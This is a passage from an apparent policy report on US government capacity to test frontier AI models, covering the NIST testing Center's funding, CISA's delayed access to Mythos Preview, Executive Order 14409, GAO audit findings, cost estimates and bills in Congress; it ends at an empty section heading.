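If Treasury ordered a $500,000 study of how well models attack banking software, the money would cover about two and a half NIST employees for a year, with nothing left for computing. The Center could not safely hire permanent staff for a single order, because Treasury might not place another. The same law lets the Center buy help from Energy, but the money would come out of the Center's own budget. IFP considers such purchases and staff loans useful stopgaps, but not enough to fund even a limited version of the Center.

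### The spring of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It instead gave access to more than 40 companies and organizations, most of which used the model to look for flaws in their own networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also markedly better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help.

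IFP says the government had more than a year of warnings that such models were coming. Even so, the White House had to set up an interagency task force in haste, and the Treasury Department and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting.

In 2025, the White House ordered a center for this kind of warning, through which banks, utilities and other companies could share information about AI-related attacks. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Andersen described its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready.

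Axios reported on 21 April that CISA had no access to Mythos, although the National Security Agency was using the model and the Center was reportedly testing it. Cairncross and the Treasury Department were negotiating access for civilian agencies. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got full access in about the second week of June, seven weeks after the Axios report. CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House.

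#### Staff, access or responsibility?

The Center was already testing Mythos with at most a few dozen employees while CISA, with more than 2,000, was still waiting for access, so a shortage of staff does not explain the delay. The Center's agreement with Anthropic probably mattered more than size. CISA belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce, but this evidently did not give it access to a model that the taskforce's chair was testing. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, so the agency knew about the danger but could not study it directly.

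Staff losses may still have contributed, because an agency without a chief AI officer could be slower to ask for a model or to show that it could use one safely. Axios found it unclear whether the turmoil at CISA had played any role. The losses matter more once an agency has access, because someone has to run the model, check the flaws it reports and help the owners of vulnerable systems fix them. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, said that CISA lacked "the bench strength" even to take its usual part in policy discussions, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

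Unclear responsibility was another, longer-lasting problem that access to Mythos alone would not have solved. Cairncross' office led the calls with technology companies, and Andersen joined some of the early ones but reportedly had little influence. An industry source told Axios that staff cuts and uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

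Politics explains some of this. A source familiar with the president's thinking told Axios that Trump associates CISA with its former director's statements about the security of the 2020 election. Much of the criticism comes from anonymous sources and former officials, who may idealize the agency they remember. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that CISA protected critical infrastructure well. But the dates show a delay in getting access, regardless of anyone's opinion of the agency.

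### What the June order asks of civilian agencies

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 was partly a response to these models. The table lists its main civilian duties, based on the text in the Federal Register.

| Duty | Lead agencies | Deadline | Money or posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue directives to protect civilian government networks, and help agencies, states and local utilities get AI security tools | CISA | 2 July | None |
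| Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury | 2 July | None |
| Look for existing grant programs that could support AI tools for finding flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July | Existing grants only |
| Expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | OPM | 1 August | More hiring, but no number |
| Create classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury and CISA, with the National Security Agency | 1 August | None |
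| Give priority to prosecuting crimes that involve hacking with AI | Justice Department | None | None |

CISA did not yet have full access to Mythos when President Trump signed the order, but the order gave the agency 30 days to help others get access to frontier models where appropriate. Andersen welcomed the larger role and told a conference that CISA's name was "all over that executive order". He promised that other agencies would have access to an AI platform within days and that binding directives would follow soon.

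The order relies on money that agencies already have. Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration sent its budget to Congress two months before the order, so the omission was not necessarily a refusal to fund the clearinghouse. Congress passed DHS's 2026 funding five weeks before the order, too early to provide for CISA's new duties. Under the current stopgap, Treasury and CISA probably have to take people and money from other work.

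The Tech Force provision is the order's only direct measure to add staff. It could help with routine security work, but most Tech Force recruits are early in their careers, and designing a classified hacking test requires years of experience.

It is also unclear who is responsible for those tests. The order assigns them jointly to Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, and the Brennan Center reads it that way. The Congressional Research Service lists the National Security Agency first for the tests and Treasury first for the voluntary framework, and considers the roles and resources for the technical work unclear. NIST, which employs the Center's testers, is only consulted. In June, Senator Budd asked the White House to let the Center continue its work alongside the other agencies, which would avoid building a second team.

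CISA's place remained uncertain on 2 November, when Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from public discussion of a new White House task force on AI. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

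## What Government Accountability Office audits found

Executive Order 14409 set deadlines for Treasury, CISA and several other agencies. GAO has checked whether agencies did what earlier AI directives required. In 2024 it found that agencies had carried out all 13 of the duties it examined, but 31 of the 35 recommendations from its 2023 audit were still open in July 2025. These audits mostly concern how agencies use and buy AI. Neither GAO nor the Commerce Department's inspector general has published a review of the Center.

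### How GAO audits a directive

GAO begins some audits at the request of members of Congress and begins others on its own authority. To audit a law or an executive order, GAO staff read the text and list each action it requires. They often review only some of these actions, such as those whose deadlines have passed. They then ask the responsible agencies for documents that prove they did the work, interview officials and rate each requirement.

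In its September 2024 audit, GAO rated a requirement "fully implemented" if the evidence satisfied all of it, "partially implemented" if it satisfied some, and not implemented if it satisfied none. For example, if a law required an agency to publish a plan for hiring and training AI specialists, a published plan that covered only hiring would count as partially implemented.

Agencies comment on a draft report before GAO publishes it. Where GAO finds a gap, it recommends a way to close it and keeps the recommendation open until the agency provides evidence that it has done so. The Environmental Protection Agency said in June 2024 that it had updated its list of AI uses, but it did not provide the list, so the recommendation stayed open. The Department of Homeland Security provided its list, but GAO found gaps in it and left that recommendation open too.

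GAO cannot compel an agency to act. In 2023 it recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tell agencies which of them had to plan for regulating AI, but OSTP disagreed. GAO later made this one of eight priority recommendations for OSTP, which still did not accept it, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*.

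GAO also depends on agencies for information. Officials at OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) declined to meet the auditors for the review that GAO published in September 2025, although OSTP sent written comments. A year later, GAO could not establish the full extent of the access that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had to computer systems at six agencies, because agencies withheld records. Two of them also challenged GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*).

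When an agency does not act on its recommendations, GAO can ask Congress to step in. GAO made 14 recommendations to the Defense Department in three reports on AI, and by August 2024 the department had implemented one. In October 2026, GAO recommended that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations.

### Four audits of civilian AI work

The table covers the four audits that say most about civilian agencies. The April 2026 audit also includes the Defense Department.

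| Published | What GAO examined | Main result | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AI inventories and legal duties at 23 civilian agencies | 10 agencies met all of their own duties, 12 met some and one was exempt | 35, of which 31 were open in July 2025 |
| September 2024 | 13 management and talent requirements of Executive Order 14110 | Agencies had fully implemented all 13 | None |
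| September 2025 | Current AI requirements in five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents | 94 requirements and ten oversight or advisory groups, without ratings | None |
| April 2026 | 13 AI purchases at four agencies | Shortages of experts, and no systematic record of lessons | Four, all open in July 2026 |

### The open recommendations from 2023

An AI inventory is an agency's yearly list of its current and planned uses of AI. For its 2023 audit, GAO compared the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the official instructions. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses in total, of which about 200 were in operation. Five agencies gave complete information on every use. The other 15 left out required details or made mistakes, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

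GAO then made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which fall into four groups.

| What GAO recommended | Total | Implemented | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the AI inventory | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Plan to bring each AI use into line with a 2020 order on trustworthy AI, or retire it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Review the agency's powers to regulate AI and submit a plan | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Carry out government-wide duties, such as issuing guidance | 6 | 3 | 3 |
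| Total | 35 | 4 | 31 |

This breakdown comes from GAO's 2024 status notes. In July 2025, GAO again counted four implemented recommendations, which left 89 percent open after 19 months. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had still not updated its inventory when GAO testified to Congress in 2025.

An agency may have carried out part of a recommendation that remains open. OMB issued most of the guidance that GAO wanted, but not the template that agencies were supposed to use for their plans. OPM estimated how many AI posts the government had and made a forecast, but it did not create or update an official job category for them. That omission probably helps explain why a reliable count of federal AI specialists is so hard to find.

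A closed recommendation can be just as misleading. GAO asked OMB to publish a schedule for its AI guidance, then closed the recommendation in July 2024 because Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, listed actions and deadlines for OMB. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, but in July 2025 GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented. Only three of the 35 recommendations had a result that did not depend on the rescinded order.

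GAO also missed at least one problem in its 2023 audit. It covered the Small Business Administration but made no recommendation to it, perhaps because the agency was one of three that reported no AI uses. In a 2026 review of AI in small business programs, GAO found that the agency had published none of the required inventories from 2021 through 2024. MeriTalk reports that the first one appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses, which officials described as "not close to full implementation."

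### What counted as "fully implemented" in 2024

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained more than 100 requirements. GAO chose 13 to audit that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had a clear deliverable. They all came from the order's sections on the government's own use of AI, on hiring and on implementation. The audit did not examine the testing of frontier models because it included no requirements from the order's part on the safety and security of AI technology.

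Here are six of the 13 requirements, with the evidence GAO accepted and what happened to each after President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

| Requirement | What GAO accepted | After the order ended |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a White House AI Council | The order itself created the council, and officials said it met every four to six weeks | The council lost its legal basis |
| Issue guidance on the government's use of AI | An OMB memorandum of March 2024 that covered nine required topics | OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 |
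| Issue yearly instructions for AI inventories | Instructions from early 2023 and a draft update | Agencies still have to prepare inventories under a 2022 law |
| Consider giving AI projects priority in the Technology Modernization Fund | Officials said the fund's board had discussed it at two meetings, and the board invited AI proposals | The one-year minimum for the priority had probably passed already |
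| Review the need for easier hiring, and allow direct hire where appropriate | An OPM memorandum of December 2023 that allowed it for four kinds of technical job | The permission runs through 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner |
| Publish a framework for approving AI cloud services sooner | A framework that the General Services Administration issued in June 2024 | The order's two-year minimum no longer applies |

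The ratings follow from GAO's definitions, but some of the evidence is thin. The order said only that the board of the Technology Modernization Fund should "consider" favoring AI projects, so the rating would have been the same if the board had briefly discussed the idea and rejected it. The board went further, and the fund made an award to the Center in July 2024, although GAO does not link the award to the board's discussions.

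OMB issued the inventory instructions in early 2023, before the order that required them, and had only a draft of the new version when GAO finished its work. The cloud framework was due in January 2024 and came out on 27 June, about five months late. GAO still rated both requirements as fully implemented because it assessed whether the evidence satisfied each requirement, not whether the agency met its deadline.

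GAO published the audit on 9 September 2024, and it was out of date by the end of January because the order was no longer in force. The duties that survived generally had another legal basis, which a council created only by a president's order lacks. Congress had required inventories by statute in 2022, so that duty remained. OMB's new memorandum kept some of the old structure, including the requirement that agencies have a chief AI officer.

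### The list of 94 requirements

In September 2025, GAO listed 94 AI requirements then in force. It counted only those that applied across the government or had government-wide effects, and that still had something left to deliver. They include yearly inventories, AI strategies due by 30 September 2025, and new rules for buying language models that comply with the administration's "unbiased AI principles". GAO did not rate any of the requirements, so the report does not show whether agencies carry them out.

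GAO also identified ten groups with a role in overseeing AI in the government. They include OSTP, the National AI Advisory Committee and a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which has a subcommittee as its "operations and implementation arm". Most of the work GAO describes is advising and coordinating. Groups that advise and coordinate could share information about a dangerous model, but they would need someone else to test it.

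GAO's summary of the requirements omits the Center's main tasks. It lists two jobs for NIST, supporting technical standards and maintaining a framework for managing AI risks, but does not mention testing frontier models. The omission is probably due to GAO's choice of documents. The Center's tasks come from the AI Action Plan, which GAO describes as a set of recommended actions and did not search for requirements. Because GAO's method starts with binding duties, it will tend to miss offices whose work is voluntary, such as the Center.

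### How agencies buy AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) comes closer to measuring capacity. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA). It read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the people who managed them. It also interviewed Commerce Department officials, mainly about NIST's government-wide work. GAO picked the 13 purchases for variety, so they do not show how common a problem is across the government.

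Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. A Veterans Affairs team struggled to decide how to compare bids for software to help process benefit claims. At CISA, a team working on a tool to detect unusual network activity was delayed because it lacked access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts. Buyers without such experts have to rely more on what sellers say about their products.

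All five agencies also had trouble testing AI before and after buying it. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. GSA had begun testing the performance of leading models, partly to see whether new versions justified their higher prices. The Center does similar work, but it checks whether a model could help someone make a weapon rather than whether it is worth buying.

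None of the four buying agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, and GAO's recommendations address that failure. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve results enough to justify the cost. Officials did not record the lessons, although the department was buying other AI tools for suicide prevention. The Federal Emergency Management Agency also did not document its finding that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. The agency had stopped using the model by February 2026.

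Written lessons would be especially useful to agencies with few experts, since a new buyer could copy a contract clause that had worked elsewhere. They also preserve knowledge when staff leave. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to finish by July 2026. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open that month, which is unsurprising only three months after the audit.

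### Why a Stanford study found much less compliance

In late 2022, before GAO's first audit in the table, Stanford researchers looked for evidence that agencies had carried out two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020 (Lawrence, Cui and Ho 2023, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*). They could verify that agencies had implemented well under 40 percent of the 45 requirements, though the paper's text and summary table give different exact shares. For 26 of the requirements, they could not tell whether agencies had complied.

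| | Stanford, 2022 | GAO, 2023 | GAO, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | All 45 in three directives | Selected ones from orders, guidance and a law | 13 of more than 100 in one order |
| Agencies | Up to 220 | 23 large civilian agencies and White House offices | Six offices and agencies |
| Evidence | Public documents | Agency documents and interviews | Agency documents and interviews |
| Result | Fewer than 40% verified | 10 of 23 agencies met all of their own duties | All 13 implemented |

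The choice of requirements probably explains much of the gap between under 40 percent and 100 percent. All 13 of GAO's requirements had a clear deliverable, and Lawrence and colleagues found that agencies did better on the parts of the two orders that set a deadline for a specific product. But agencies missed all four clear deadlines in the AI in Government Act.

Findings also depend on access to evidence. The Stanford researchers used only public documents, so they could not have known about a discussion at a board meeting unless someone published the minutes, whereas GAO could ask officials. An outside study will therefore report more unknowns, while GAO risks accepting official statements that nobody can check.

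Politics may also have contributed. The 2024 audit checked whether agencies had carried out an order from the president then in office, whose staff were pushing them to meet its deadlines. The Stanford study checked two orders from the previous president, who had left office nearly two years earlier.

The Stanford and GAO results are closer on AI inventories, which both examined. The Stanford researchers found that 57 percent of the 37 large parent agencies they checked had not published an inventory. A year later, GAO found that most major agencies had reported their AI uses, but only five had done so completely. Compliance was still poor but had apparently improved, though the two samples differ.

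One of the orders required agencies with regulatory powers over AI to publish plans but did not name the agencies, so it was unclear to both GAO and the researchers which ones it covered. The researchers asked a member of the White House committee in charge, got no answer, and made their own list of 41 agencies. Only five of those had published a plan. GAO recommended that OSTP identify the agencies, which would have settled the question, but OSTP rejected the recommendation.

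### Compliance is not capacity

An agency can comply with a directive without having the capacity to achieve its purpose. The Department of Energy complied by publishing one of the five plans that the Stanford researchers found, but it had written "None" in every section. That may have been an honest answer, since Energy regulates few uses of AI. But the plan did not show that the department's laboratories hold much of the government's expertise on nuclear weapons.

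The Stanford researchers concluded that agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leaders, and that vague instructions made matters worse. Their conclusion is plausible, but a missing document is weak evidence of missing capacity. An agency's leaders might skip a plan they consider pointless even if they have plenty of experts, and an agency with no experts might pay a consultant to submit every form on time.

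Most other audits of civilian AI work also examine agencies' own use of AI. GAO reported in 2025 that AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found that the department had missed OMB's deadlines for governing AI, according to Executive Gov. The Energy Department's inspector general warned in December 2025 that the department had no overall framework for governing AI, MeriTalk reported. Fixing these weaknesses would not help the government find out whether a new model can break into a power company's network.

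GAO's November 2026 technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, is closer to the Center's work. It describes how attackers and defenders use AI, including a June 2026 case in which an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against security products. It covers what the technology can do but does not examine how well a federal office can measure those capabilities.

Some GAO audits do measure capacity. Its report on the IRS counted the AI specialists who had left and the projects that stopped as a result. Its October 2026 review of the Pentagon found that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). An audit that checked only whether the Pentagon had assigned the job to an office would have found full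 compliance. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing problem.

### Why there is no audit of the Center

GAO's April 2026 report briefly describes what the Center intends to do but does not assess its performance. The 2023 audit led to two recommendations for the Commerce Department, but they concern the department's own AI uses.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is the other obvious auditor. Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) lists two projects specific to NIST, one on grants for manufacturing institutes and one on payments to semiconductor companies. The second began in August, when Scott (2026) notified NIST's director in *Audit of NIST's Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements*. The project in the plan closest to frontier AI concerns exports of advanced computing technology to the United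 Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Another Commerce bureau controls those exports.

The Center's small budget probably helps explain why the inspector general has not audited it, despite the importance of its job. The inspector general oversees a department with a yearly budget of around $11 billion, and the Center gets about 0.1 percent of it. The law requires the semiconductor audit, while an audit of the Center would have to compete with audits of other risks. In its budget request, Commerce OIG (2026) lists the integration of AI and NIST's outdated, dilapidated buildings among the department's most serious challenges.

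The closest thing to a capacity audit at NIST covers its national database of software vulnerabilities. *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) reports that the inspector general found NIST struggling with a growing backlog and without a sustainable process for managing the database. The inspector general could reach this finding because the work forms a queue, so an auditor can count how many vulnerabilities came in, how many NIST processed and how long the rest have waited.

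The Center's work is harder to judge because no rule states which models it must test, how soon or how thoroughly. Comparing the number of reports with NIST's yearly target would reveal little about their quality. An auditor could instead compare the Center's results with later findings. If outside researchers got a model to do something dangerous that the Center had said it could not do, the auditor could ask whether the testers had lacked time, skill, computing power or access. This would require auditors who understand evaluations well, because there is no universal AI test to use as a standard.

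Such an audit could also test claims that now rest on journalism and opinion. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the Center has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence, and that it was only peripherally involved in the administration's decisions about several frontier models in 2026. GAO could ask who used the Center's results in those decisions. It could also count the tests of American models and any reports that the White House held back. GAO would need cooperation from officials who may not want to give it, including Michael Kratsios, whose office, OSTP, declined to meet GAO's auditors in 2025.

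## What adequate oversight would cost, and proposals to supply it

The most detailed estimate of how much money the Center needs comes from IFP, a think tank, since no auditor has produced one. IFP calculated in 2026 that carrying out all of the Center's tasks under the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million a year, about eight times the Center's current budget. A limited Center that did only the most important work would cost $26 million.

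IFP wants the government to provide more money and compares the larger sum to the price of a single F-35 fighter jet. It also consulted people at organizations that test AI models, who probably consider such testing important. But it published its main assumptions, so outsiders can check most of the arithmetic and see how changing the assumptions affects the result.

### How the estimate reaches $84 million

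IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the General Schedule in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, office space, equipment and other running costs. This gives about $350,000 per person. The multiplier comes from NIST's budget for fiscal 2025, in which the research account's internal costs, excluding grants and outside contracts, were 1.78 times its salaries.

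IFP then sorts the Center's tasks into four workstreams. The table's headcounts are each workstream's cost divided by $351,360 (1.8 times the salary). The results are almost exactly whole numbers, so the costs evidently cover only staff.

| Workstream | Cost in millions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI experts into government | $3.5 | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 | 70 |
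| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 | 148 |

Nearly half of the money would pay for developing tests and standards. That share could fall later if the tests last for years, as IFP expects.

The next step adds leaders, operations staff and other support, at one person for every six to ten technical staff. Overhead adds a further 10 percent. Contracts and grants then add 10 percent of the total so far, and computing adds 8 percent. The table shows each step in millions of dollars.

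| Step | One support post per ten staff | One per six | One per four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Overhead | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Computing | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Total | 74 | 79 | 84 |

The stated ratios give a total of $74 million to $79 million. A total of $84 million would require about 36 support staff, or one for every four people in the workstreams. IFP may have counted leaders and briefing staff separately from other support. If so, the Center would employ about 184 people, at least five times as many as it probably has now.

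The overhead step may count some costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already includes office space and similar expenses. Removing the step would lower the total by nearly $8 million, but the choice of tasks for the Center affects the total much more. At the same prices, the limited Center would employ about 57 people. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but not work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, or add AI incidents to industry standards for emergency response.

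NIST's request of $27 million for 2027 is close to the cost of the limited version. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it does not reflect what the government learned that spring.

### Pay and computing

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The pay rows change only salaries and benefits, with benefits at 37 percent of salary, as in NIST's 2027 request. The rows on AI use replace the $5.7 million for computing with the cost of giving each of the 109 people who would develop or run evaluations as much AI use as OpenAI's median researcher.

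| Change to the $84 million estimate | Yearly total in millions |
|---|---|
| Everyone earns NIST's average budgeted salary, about $146,000 | $71 |
| Everyone earns the ceiling for critical technical experts, about $290,000 | $108 |
| Computing costs double | $90 |
| AI use at OpenAI's rate of August 2026, $150,000 per person | $95 |
| AI use at OpenAI's rate of November 2026, $600,000 per person | $144 |
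| Pay at the expert ceiling and AI use at the November rate | $168 |

Computing is the larger uncertainty. The estimate allows about $52,000 a year for each of the 109 evaluators, or $210 per working day, compared with the $2,400 of computing a day that OpenAI's median researcher used by November. That allowance would also have to cover running the models under test. IFP sets the computing budget as a share of staff costs, although the cost of running a test doesn't depend on its designer's salary.

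The November rate is probably too high for an office that tests models instead of building them, but even at a third of that rate, $200,000 per person, the total would be about $100 million.

Pay has a smaller effect on the total, but low pay could leave posts empty. IFP uses one salary for everyone and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers. A realistic budget would probably include salaries well above $195,200 for a few dozen specialists and below it for many other staff.

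### Estimates that include secure computing

The earlier FAS memo, from 2025, proposed an enlarged Center with 80 to 150 technical staff. The Center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Spreading the setup cost over ten years would bring the total to roughly $80 million to $180 million a year.

Much of the difference from the $84 million estimate comes from secure computing. FAS wants a facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by a hostile government. Testers could then hold a copy of a company's model and examine its internal workings. The memo also suggests renting less protected computing from the Department of Energy for ordinary tests, which would keep the expensive facility small.

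The Center would not need such a facility for every test. It can connect to the company's servers to measure how well a model finds software flaws. But a secure facility takes a long time to build, so FAS wants planning to start immediately.

### How fast the Center could grow

NIST left a quarter of its AI money unspent in fiscal 2025, which gives reason to doubt that the Center could use eight or ten times its budget. With a budget of $84 million, the Center alone would have to spend more than twice the $38.2 million that NIST obligated for all its AI work that year. Late budgets, slow spend plans and hiring limits probably caused much of the underspending, and a larger appropriation would not fix any of them.

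Suppose the Center starts with 30 people, grows by 50 a year, and spends its full allowance for contracts and computing from the beginning. At the costs assumed in the $84 million estimate, it could spend the following amounts.

| Year | Average staff | Spending in millions | Left over from $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | $34 | $50 |
| 2 | 105 | $53 | $31 |
| 3 | 155 | $73 | $11 |
| 4 | 182 | $83 | $1 |

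Growing by 50 people a year would be difficult, since NIST planned only 34 new posts for 2027 and none of the Center's teams is hiring. The objection is therefore right about the first two years, but it is a better argument for a gradual increase than for a permanently small budget. NIST can also carry some money over from one year to the next, as it did with $81 million of research funding in 2025, though members of Congress may take large leftover sums as a sign that the office has too much money.

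FAS suggests a five-year authorization with milestones and multi-year appropriations. GAO would review the Center after three years, and the National Academies would separately judge the technical quality of its work. That would give Congress a chance to stop the funding increases if the Center wasn't using the money well.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills would give the Center a basis in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House bill, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 3952, with one other Republican and two Democrats.

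| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Authorizes $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Sets no amount in the section that creates the Center |
| Critical technical experts | Up to 15 for the Center | Up to 30 for all of NIST, until 30 December 2035 |
| New power over companies | None | None |
| Checks on the Center | Yearly report to Congress on its budget, goals and staffing gaps | Yearly inspector general audits of temporary fellows |
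| Progress | Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026 | Referred to committee on 26 February 2026 |

Without a law establishing the Center, a commerce secretary could close or reorganize it much more easily. Transformer argues that such a law would protect the Center from a hostile administration and might help it attract talent. H.R. 9363 would also entitle the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

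The bill is weaker on openness. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not release a company's information without its consent. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would give companies less reason to fear cooperating, but it would also prevent regulators from acting on shared information that revealed a serious danger.

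S. 3952 has a different problem. Only the Center and the company that supplied confidential information could see it, though NIST's director could share combined data that did not identify the company. This restriction could prevent the Center from showing a worrying test record to the Department of Energy weapons scientists who could interpret it.

The audits in S. 3952 would cover "temporary fellows", a category in the bill that includes contractors, consultants and anyone else working for an agency who is not a federal employee. They would not cover the critical technical experts. Auditors would count the fellows, report who pays them and check that they do not make decisions reserved for officials. NIST does not currently publish such figures for the Center.

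#### The $20 million limit

The $20 million that H.R. 9363 would authorize is twice the Center's recent appropriation but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. House rules let members object to an appropriation above the authorized level. The House often waives those rules, but the bill as written could make the administration's request slightly harder to pass.

Obernolte offered one amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year and another to let the Center hire as many technical experts as its work required. He withdrew both, according to the House Science Committee. The committee adopted other amendments that gave the Center more work without raising its budget. They covered standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

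Roll Call reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right amount. Committee chairman Brian Babin supported a higher figure and wanted to settle the amount later, without endangering the bill. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

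Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that stops bills from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million in this case. Both explanations can be true. The $100 million figure also appears in an earlier draft by Obernolte, but neither he nor the committee has published a breakdown. It is therefore weaker evidence of what the Center needs than the $84 million estimate, even though the two figures are similar.

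H.R. 9363 authorizes money through fiscal 2032 but would expire five years after becoming law. If the president signed it in January 2027, the Center's legal basis would end in January 2032, about eight months before the end of that fiscal year.

#### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by 5 December 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee vote in June, and S. 3952 has apparently not moved since February. In September, some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed expires. Supporters could still attach the text to a larger bill, such as the spending package Congress has to settle, or reintroduce it next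 year.

### More money without more authority

A larger Center still could not make anyone act on its findings. Transformer describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026. The Center had apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline, and its director had reportedly been briefed on the technical findings. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Center's results seem to have had little influence on it, and an extra $70 million would probably not have changed that.

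The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but its record is evidence that a well-staffed office can still influence companies if it finds flaws that they missed. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers discovered and none that the Center did. The comparison is imperfect because the Center may report its findings privately.

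Legal powers would be of limited use without staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that requires the Center to evaluate models before release. The Center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the Center missed a deadline. If four companies submitted models in the same month and the Center had enough staff to test only two, the other two companies could legally release their models untested once the deadline passed.

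Anthropic, whose models the Center tests, wants the government to have stronger powers. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Mandatory testing would make the Center's capacity more important, because a shortage of testers would either delay products or let them through unchecked.

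### What the administration has said and could do itself

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing in July 2026 that the Center "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop reported that he said testing experts could easily earn more at companies and that the Center should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He did not endorse $100 million or any other amount, so $27 million for 2027 remains the administration's only formal request. President Trump has emphasized voluntary action, asking AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

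The administration could supply some money without a new law. IFP puts NIST's research account at about $1.1 billion and estimates that the agency's leaders control how roughly 70 percent of it is used. Raising the Center's funding from $11 million to $84 million would take about 7 percent of the account. The money would come from other laboratories, as it did when NIST started the Center, and many of them already face cuts under the 2027 request.

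The Commerce Department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. The fund would suit a secure computing facility better than salaries, which the Center must pay every year. For lasting growth, IFP puts most weight on the president's budget request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027. A request for $84 million would make that figure the starting point for negotiations, though it would not bind Congress.

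### A research center run by a contractor

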